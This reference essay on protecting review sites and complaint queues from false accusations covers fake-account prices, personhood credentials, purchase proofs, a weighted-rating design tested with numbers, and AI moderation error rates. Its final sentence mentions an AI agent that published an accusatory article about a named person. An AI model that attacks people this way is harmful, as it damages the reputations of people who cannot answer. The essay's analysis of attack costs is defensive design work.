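The design relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography, as was the case in 2024. Issuers would need to be able to replace their cryptographic methods quickly if AI became able to break them.

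### What a fake account costs

Most sites now check people by texting a code to a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of what these vendors charge. The researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most traffic, and calculate prices from four at a time. According to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the index tracks daily prices in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms.

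In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and photo ID rules apply. It cost 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. Worldwide, the average was 10 cents for an account on X and 12 cents for one on Amazon.

When the researchers bought phone numbers to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If a vendor charges 26 cents per number and gives no refund when a number fails, a verified account costs about $1.24 at the first success rate and 29 cents at the second. Much of the difference in success rates comes from whether the vendor uses physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which many platforms block.

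The website of the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index gives a typical price of about 50 cents for registering an account, a tenth of the $5 that one seller charged for a false Google review. Registration is therefore probably a small part of the seller's costs.

At these prices, some of the limits on accusers are cheap to get around. If each account is limited to two undecided reports, an attacker could buy the 4,900 accounts needed to flood a queue for $490, at 10 cents each.

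A site can make false reviews more expensive by accepting only local phone numbers. False reviews of a restaurant in Tokyo would then require Japanese numbers, which cost about 19 times as much as American ones. But the site would also block reviews from foreign tourists. The Cambridge researchers suggest regulating SIM cards instead. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to ban the banks of SIM cards that vendors use, though an attacker can still buy numbers registered elsewhere.

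### What renting a credential might cost

Accounts that have passed identity checks are already for sale, although personhood credentials are too new to have a price index. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler whose stock includes TikTok accounts that have met China's real-name requirement, so buyers benefit from an identity check that somebody else passed.

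An attacker who rents credentials has to pay people enough to make up for what they risk, which may not be much. Giving each site a different pseudonym protects people's privacy, but it also makes their credentials cheaper to rent, because a ban on one site doesn't affect their accounts on others. Someone who never reviews restaurants might give up their pseudonym on a restaurant review site for a few dollars, then do the same on a hundred other sites they don't use.

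If people accepted $5 each, the 4,900 accounts would cost $24,500 instead of $490. After moderators banned those accounts, the attacker would have to find another 4,900 people, any of whom could expose the scheme. A small attack would still be affordable, since twenty people would cost only $100.

A site can make it harder to lend a credential by periodically checking that the original holder is still the one using it. World, a company that issues iris-based credentials, compares a live selfie with an image stored on the user's phone. If a site required this check before every accusation, people who lend their credentials would have to take a selfie each time. Honest accusers would have to take one too, and Adler and colleagues warn that AI is getting better at faking selfies.

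*Pseudonym Systems* (2000) suggests making the secret key valuable to its owner. If the key that proves Maria is a person could also sign contracts in her name, she would not give it to a stranger. But a thief would then gain more by stealing it. Maria could also still open an account herself and give an AI agent the password. Adler and colleagues accept that people will do this, but argue that one account can do only limited harm without many others to support its claims. That is true of a political rumour, but a single detailed accusation can hurt a private person or a small shop.

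### Human checks in 2026

World's credential, World ID, is the largest attempt so far to give each person a single proof of being human. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded World. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they have not enrolled before. *Personhood credentials* has several lead authors who worked at OpenAI or Microsoft, and it thanks an employee of World's parent company for advice, but it says that it does not endorse World ID.

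Adler and colleagues report that World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, while its rival Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) put World's total at about 17.9 million people in April 2026. Only about 1.1 million of them were in North America, according to Drecksler's *Sam Altman's World expanded its human verification platform* (2026). A review site that accepted complaints only from World ID holders would therefore exclude more than 99% of North Americans.

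Companies have mostly adopted World ID for purposes other than reviews and abuse reports. Tinder uses it to show that a real person is behind a dating profile, and DocuSign is testing it for electronic signatures. In October 2026 Zoom made it available to all its business customers. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) explains that the system compares the Orb's image with a live selfie and the Zoom video, then displays a badge for 24 hours by default, which an employer can extend to 30 days. World launched the Zoom product alongside a set of tools for banks, but named no bank as a customer.

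Each company also chooses how strict a check it wants. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the app handles three types of proof, one of which, Proof of Human, still requires a visit to an Orb. A badge on an accuser's account would therefore mean little unless readers knew which check the accuser had passed.

Several regulators have acted against World. In 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning people and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, and the Philippine privacy commission told it to stop operating. Both the court and the Philippine commission found that people's consent was invalid because World had given them cryptocurrency for signing up. Such payments are also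 a security problem, because people who enrol only for the money have little reason not to share their credentials.

Governments could build credentials on identity documents that people already have. Adler and colleagues mention that British Columbia already issues something similar. They also list the EU's digital identity wallet as a project with compatible aims, since it is meant to let people prove facts about themselves without revealing more than they need to.

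### What a receipt adds

A personhood check limits how many accusations one party can make, while a purchase check shows that the accuser had dealings with the accused. Each stops some accusers whom the other lets through:

| Accuser | Personhood check | Purchase check |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker with 1,000 accounts | Gets one account per issuer | Has to make 1,000 purchases |
| A competitor who tells one lie | Passes | Has to make one purchase |
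| A real customer who lies | Passes | Passes |
| A former employee with a true complaint | Passes | Fails |
| A cheated customer without identity papers | May fail | Passes |

Neither check catches a real customer who lies. A site still has to examine the complaint itself, or rely on penalties and other customers' reports.

Complaints from different people aren't necessarily independent. If a seller's competitor asked five employees to complain, all five would pass a personhood check, but a reader would learn almost nothing about the seller from their complaints.

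Some evidence suggests that purchase checks keep out false accusations. The 2014 comparison of hotel reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia found signs of bad-mouthing on TripAdvisor, where anyone can post. The lower ratings in Trustpilot's unverified reviews are weaker evidence, because some of that criticism is honest. Neither comparison shows how many true complaints a site would lose if it required proof of purchase. Ramji and colleagues base their ratings on payments partly because a personhood credential certifies who somebody is, not how good their service is.

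A receipt usually identifies the customer, which is a problem for anyone who fears retaliation. The cryptography behind personhood credentials could help, because it can also prove other facts about a person without identifying them. In the Munich case, the anonymous reviewer could have proved that she was one of the surgeon's roughly 300 nose patients that year without revealing which one. This would have settled the dispute over whether she was a patient. But her review also described a second operation, which only about 60 of those patients were likely to need. At a small practice, a proof like this could leave only two or three possible authors.

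It also matters who issues the receipt. A shop could give proofs of purchase to its friends and withhold them from customers who seemed unhappy, and a fake shop would issue none. A bank or payment company would be a better issuer, since it has a record of the payment even if the goods never arrived. A proof of booking is weaker because it doesn't show that the guest came. Someone who complains about a police station or a prison may have no record of the visit except the institution's own.

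### Problems for honest accusers

Whoever issues credentials can also issue them to people who don't exist. If a government runs campaigns against dissidents, as the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described, it could give its operators thousands of extra credentials and deny them to its critics. A site that accepted this government's credentials would count each extra one as a real person and might ignore the campaign's victims. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. Audits might not catch a few thousand extra credentials among tens of millions, so a site would also need a way to stop accepting credentials from an issuer it no longer trusted.

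Adler and colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and that refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. Issuers that use biometrics or vouching could reach some of these people. But vouching requires connections, and many civil liberties groups object to biometrics.

A fixed pseudonym can expose an accuser even when the cryptography works. Suppose a nurse has reviewed restaurants near her home for years and then accuses her hospital on the same site. All her reviews carry the same pseudonym, so the hospital could work out who she is from where and when she eats. If the site allowed each person several accounts that nobody could link, she could use a new one for the accusation, but attackers would get extra accounts too. Sites can also recognise people by their browsers, which a personhood credential doesn't prevent.

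For many people, though, the alternative to a personhood credential may be showing government ID. *Anonymous credentials* (2026), a primer on the cryptography, warns that countries that implement ID requirements badly could create a record of everything a citizen does online, and that sites which depend on advertising have a strong financial reason to keep the data. A credential that proves only that someone is a person protects accusers much better than showing ID does.

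Permanent bans would also make some false accusations more damaging. At present, someone who loses an account to a mass-reporting campaign can open another. With one pseudonym per person, the campaign could shut its target out permanently. Rulings by Appeals Centre Europe show that platforms do suspend people by mistake. To limit the harm, bans could expire, perhaps after a year, except in the worst cases. Attackers could then return as well, but each would get back only one account per issuer.

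## A combined design, tested with numbers

A review site can combine these defences so that an attacker who gets past one still faces another. The design below is this reference's own proposal for a site that publishes star ratings and runs a complaint queue. Most of its parts are already in use somewhere, but nobody has tested them together, so the tests here are calculations for an invented restaurant.

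### Sorting accusations and capping the weakest

The site first sorts accusations by evidence. A customer has proof of a purchase, booking or visit, preferably from a payment company rather than the business itself. A verified person has a personhood credential or something like it, but no proof of dealings with the business. A stranger has neither. All three can post, and a label on each review tells readers which kind of author wrote it.

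Customers' ratings count in full. Strangers' ratings of a business, taken together, count for at most 5% as much as its customers' ratings. If a restaurant has 400 customer ratings, strangers share at most 20 votes. Ten strangers would each get a full vote, while 10,000 would each get 1/500 of a vote. Verified people have a joint limit of 10%, because someone could otherwise fill that class cheaply with rented credentials. Both percentages are judgement calls.

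Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which ones deserve recommending, has used a similar limit since September 2023. According to *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022), users gain trust by having an e-mail address that is hard to get in bulk, such as one from the World Health Organization, or by getting other users to vouch for them. For each video, the software gives less trusted raters extra weight, up to a joint maximum of two votes plus 10% of the combined trust of everyone who rated it. With 400 fully trusted raters, the maximum would be 42 votes, about twice what the 5% limit allows. In simulations, tighter limits on how far a vote could move a score protected scores better against hostile users, but looser limits were more accurate when most users were honest.

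Yelp gives its weakest class no weight, because only recommended reviews count towards a business's average (Yelp, 2026). Yelp received about 22 million reviews in 2025. Its software recommended about 70% of them and did not recommend 17%, and staff removed another 11%. Excluding unrecommended reviews prevents a flood of them from changing the average, but it also means that a complaint the software does not recommend can never affect the score.

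The 5% limit protects the restaurant better than it protects honest strangers. If ten honest strangers had complained before 10,000 false complaints arrived, their combined weight would fall from ten votes to 0.02 votes. Their complaints therefore need another way to reach a moderator.

### From complaint to decision

Anyone who wants the site to remove a review, suspend an account or delist a business sends a complaint to the queue. Many accusers will be businesses. On Trustpilot in 2024, businesses flagged 601,000 reviews and consumers flagged 92,000, according to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*. The rules below apply both to a hotel that reports a guest's review and to a guest who reports the hotel.

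Software groups complaints by target and then by likely common source, looking for accounts that were opened together, paid for from one place or used from the same device. Moderators might then see one case with three apparent sources instead of 300 reports. Real victims can also look like a single source, for example if they all used the hotel's Wi-Fi, so a moderator can split a group when the complaints differ in detail.

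If strangers suddenly post far more reviews of a business than usual, the site accepts the reviews but holds them for up to three days while it checks them. A notice on the page gives the number of held reviews without suggesting who is at fault. Customers' reviews skip the hold, so people with proof of a fraud can warn others immediately. Google instead pauses all new reviews of the business, as Samantaray describes, and Yelp may do the same. In the United States in 2025, Yelp placed 266 alerts on businesses connected to accusations of discrimination and more than 1,190 on other businesses that had attracted public attention. It removed more than 80,000 reviews in connection with these alerts, or about 55 per alert.

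The site takes severe action, like a suspension or delisting, only on specific evidence that a moderator can check without trusting the accuser, such as a payment record, a message in the site's own database or a health inspector's report. No number of complaints is enough by itself. If there is immediate danger, the site may act before it has evidence, but it reverses the action after a week if none has turned up.

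The accused learns what the complaint alleges, though not who made it, and has a week to reply. The site publishes the reply next to the accusation. When a business disputes a stranger's review and the author doesn't respond, the review stays readable but stops counting towards the score. This is a compromise between deleting the review, which is the German default, and letting it count, which is the opposite default. A business can have a customer's review removed only by providing evidence that it is false.

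The right to reply also has to cover decisions made under the site's own rules. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms of service rather than on the law.

Staff also decide a random sample of cases a second time, without seeing the first decision, to estimate the error rate. If about 88% of decisions are right, checking 130 decisions gives an estimate within five or six percentage points, and getting within one point takes about 4,000. The site needs separate samples of accepted and rejected complaints, since the overall error rate could be low even if many victims' complaints were wrongly rejected.

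Finally, the site records how many of each accuser's complaints moderators upheld. The record affects only how soon a moderator reads the next complaint. An account without a record starts near the bottom of the scale because, as Prost points out, if the site ignored a missing record, accusers would benefit from whitewashing, which means escaping a bad record by opening a new account. The record also gives accusers something to lose, though too little to deter anyone who stands to gain much more than a new account costs. Google restricted more than 782,000 accounts on Maps in 2025, or one for about every 370 reviews it blocked or removed. Either a fairly small number of accounts wrote most of those reviews, or most authors lost only the review and didn't have their accounts restricted.

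Adding checks also adds false alarms. If each of *m* independent checks wrongly flags a share *t* of honest people, the share that at least one check flags is

1 − (1 − *t*)^*m*.

Five checks that each flag 5% of honest accusers would together flag about 23% of them. Failing a check in this design therefore usually delays a complaint instead of ending it, and customers who prove their purchase skip the checks that this proof makes unnecessary.

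### What AI can do in the queue

Software has to do much of the sorting at this scale, and it makes many mistakes. In the first half of 2025, Google compared its automated decisions on Maps with human judgements of a random sample of contributions from Europe. The software was right 88% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 81% to 92%. Accuracy varied by language, from 72% in Maltese to 94% in Greek and Norwegian. These figures are hard to interpret because they combine wrong removals with missed violations. For example, if 12% of contributions broke the rules, a program that approved everything would also be right 88% of the time.

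*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports false alarms and misses separately for several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged only 10% but missed 54%. The best models of 2026 are far stronger than either, but among the models tested, those with fewer false alarms tended to miss more harmful content.

Suppose a site used these models to filter the flooded queue of 10,000 reports, 200 of them true, from which moderators can read 500 a day. If the error rates carried over, moderators picking at random from what each model kept would get these results:

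| Filter | True reports kept | False reports kept | True reports that moderators read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 9,800 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 184 | 8,330 | 11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 92 | 980 | 43 |

The model that misses more than half of the true reports is the more useful one here, because false reports take up most of the moderators' time. But it rejects 108 true reports each day. If moderators read a random sample of 50 of the 8,928 rejected reports each day, they would find a true one about every other day. Over a few months, this would give a fair estimate of how many true reports the model rejects, but it would recover very few of them.

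A model can also put reports in the wrong order. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested language models on software vulnerabilities and found that every model rated too many of them as more urgent than they were. Accusers also exaggerate, so a model that overrates urgency would send too many inflated complaints to the top of the queue, and moderators would have little reason to trust the order.

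In 2025, Yelp's systems filtered out nearly 500,000 reviews, about 2% of the year's total, for appearing to be AI-written. Yelp's announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate. Yelp forbids reviewers to use AI writing tools, but the design here allows them because a customer may need help describing what happened.

AI may be more useful before a complaint reaches the queue. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested assistants for people who report illegal content under EU law. One type, evaluative AI, generally sets out evidence for and against a conclusion instead of recommending one. It made people less likely to follow the assistant when the assistant was wrong. The study also warns that easier reporting could increase the number of reports. A site could have an assistant ask for the order number, the date and any photographs before it accepts a complaint. Honest accusers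 would leave out fewer details, but an attacker's agent would easily answer the same questions.

In this design, AI may group complaints, suggest which to review first, check order numbers against payment records and ask for missing details. Only a moderator can take severe action or close a case that includes specific evidence.

### A flood, a scandal and fifty bought meals

Take a restaurant with 400 customer ratings that average 4.5. It normally gets ten new ratings a week, one of them a single star.

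An attacker posts 10,000 one-star reviews from strangers' accounts, which would cost $1,000 at ten cents each. A plain average would fall to 1.13. With the strangers limited to 20 votes, the score becomes

(400 × 4.5 + 20 × 1) / 420 ≈ 4.33.

Another 10,000 reviews would not change the score. The attacker would do better to rent credentials from verified people. If 40 people each rented one out for $5, the attacker could fill the verified class too for $200, and the score would drop to 4.04.

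Now suppose the restaurant makes people ill, and 50 customers give it one star in one week. The score becomes

(400 × 4.5 + 50 × 1) / 450 ≈ 4.11.

The limit on strangers has no effect here, because every complaint counts in full. The restaurant still looks good because 400 satisfied customers outweigh 50 sick ones, so the design needs a separate alert for a surge of bad ratings from customers.

The alert could go off whenever at least six customers give one star in the same week. If ordinary complaints arrive independently at an average of one a week, this would happen by chance in about 0.06% of weeks. A site with 100,000 such restaurants would get around 60 false alarms a week, few enough for moderators to check. If separate customers describe the same harm, the site puts a warning above the average. It also shows the average for the last four weeks, which would be about 2.6 in this case.

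In the third test, an attacker buys 50 meals at $30 each, for $1,500, and leaves 50 one-star reviews within a week. The score again falls to 4.11 and the recent average to 2.6. No formula based on ratings can distinguish this attack from the scandal. The alert is also cheaper to attack than the average, since six meals for $180 would set it off. A moderator therefore looks at the complaints before the site publishes a warning. Fifty diners who fell ill on one evening would also have paid within hours of one another, so the timing of the payments is weak evidence of an attack. More useful evidence would be a doctor's note, an inspector's findings, or payment cards that all belong to one company.

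| Test | Attacker's cost | Plain average | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 strangers | $1,000 | 1.13 | 4.33 |
| 50 honest customers | none | 4.11 | 4.11, with a warning |
| 50 bought meals | $1,500 | 4.11 | 4.11, with a check by a moderator |

Under the limit, any number of one-star reviews from strangers can do only as much damage as twenty from customers, which would cost an attacker about $600 in meals. Bringing the score down to 3.8 would take 100 meals, or $3,000, compared with $500 at the price one seller charged for false Google reviews. The cost of an attack depends heavily on the price of the product. Fifty nights at a $150 hotel would cost $7,500, while fifty of the one-cent purchases that Ramji and colleagues studied would cost 50 cents.

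### What each defence relies on

Prost advises subjecting every kind of action to at least two checks that rely on different scarce resources. The table applies this advice to the design, using the prices above.

| Defence | Scarce thing | What an attacker must spend | Whom it may wrongly silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of experience | Real purchases | $30 a review at the restaurant | Neighbours, former employees, customers without records |
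| Proof of personhood | One credential per person | Perhaps $5 to rent each credential | People without identity papers |
| Limit on strangers' joint weight | Ratings from real customers | $600 in meals to match the largest flood | Honest strangers, however many |
| Grouping by source | Independent accusers | Separate devices, cards and histories | Victims who share a workplace or network |
| Holding sudden surges | Time | Weeks of slow posting | Strangers with an urgent warning, for up to three days |
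| Specific evidence | Records the attacker does not control | A forgery that passes inspection | Victims of private threats |
| Notice and reply | Facts the accused can check | A story that is hard to disprove | People who fear retaliation |
| Random audits | Moderators' time | A lie that survives a second look | Nobody directly, but the queue moves more slowly |
| Accuracy records | Complaints that moderators upheld | Months of correct reports from each account | Newcomers and people moderators misjudged |

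An attacker who buys a meal gets past the limit on strangers but still faces the alert and a moderator. One who rents a credential faces only the limit on verified people and the grouping, so rented credentials are the design's weakest point at these prices.

### Where the design fails

Forged receipts do the most damage, because they make the site count strangers as customers. Suppose the attacker submits 10,000 forged receipts and the site catches 99% of them. The 100 that pass would lower the score to 3.8, as much as buying $3,000 in meals would. Even if only 0.2% passed, those 20 receipts would lower the score as much as the whole flood of strangers. An AI agent can produce such images cheaply, so the site should not accept an uploaded picture as proof. It could require confirmation directly from the payment company, but then customers who paid in cash would count as strangers.

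Patient attackers can stay below the alert. In an undercover test for *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, the British consumer organisation Which? bought reviews for invented businesses. Google's checks did not keep the fakes out, and on Trustpilot the reviews arrived more slowly. If the attacker at the restaurant buys two meals a week for 25 weeks, there is about a 62% chance that the alert never goes off. But the restaurant gets 250 ordinary ratings in that time, so the score ends at 4.25 instead of 4.11. At one meal a week for 50 weeks, it ends at 4.32.

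A second alert covering 13 weeks would help, since two false complaints a week would triple the usual number, from about 13 to 39. The alert would help less if agents gave every account its own card, a believable history and some honest reviews of other restaurants. Grouping would then find 50 separate sources, and a moderator would have to judge the complaints by their content and the restaurant's replies.

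Small businesses get much less protection. A café with eight customer ratings averaging 4.5 falls to 3.8 if an attacker buys two meals, for $60 in total, and leaves two one-star ratings. Two complaints are too few to trigger a surge alert. For a new business with no customer ratings, warnings from strangers would not affect the score at all, because their combined weight is capped at 5% of the customers' weight, which is zero. Tournesol's fixed allowance of two votes would let those warnings count, but with that allowance and its 10% rule, a flood of ratings from strangers could lower the café's average from 4.5 to 3.6. The site could avoid this trade-off by showing no average until a business has 20 customer ratings, but readers would then have to read the complaints themselves.

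In a small community, people can often guess who wrote a complaint even without a name. Tournesol lets users keep their ratings private for this reason, but it counts private ratings at half weight because outsiders cannot check them. A review site that did the same would halve the votes of the people with the most to fear. Yelp protects reviewers by resisting legal demands for their identities. It says it avoided handing over personal information for 99% of the accounts targeted by such demands in 2025.

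The combined design cannot control accusations published elsewhere. It can only limit what happens when their readers come to the site. About 75% of Yelp's alerts for unusual activity or public attention in 2025 followed viral social media posts, and Yelp removed more than 63,100 reviews in those cases. Under the design, people who had read such a post but never visited the business would count as strangers or verified people, and their ratings would have little effect. The post would stay online without the business's reply beside it, as the AI agent's article about Scott Shambaugh did.
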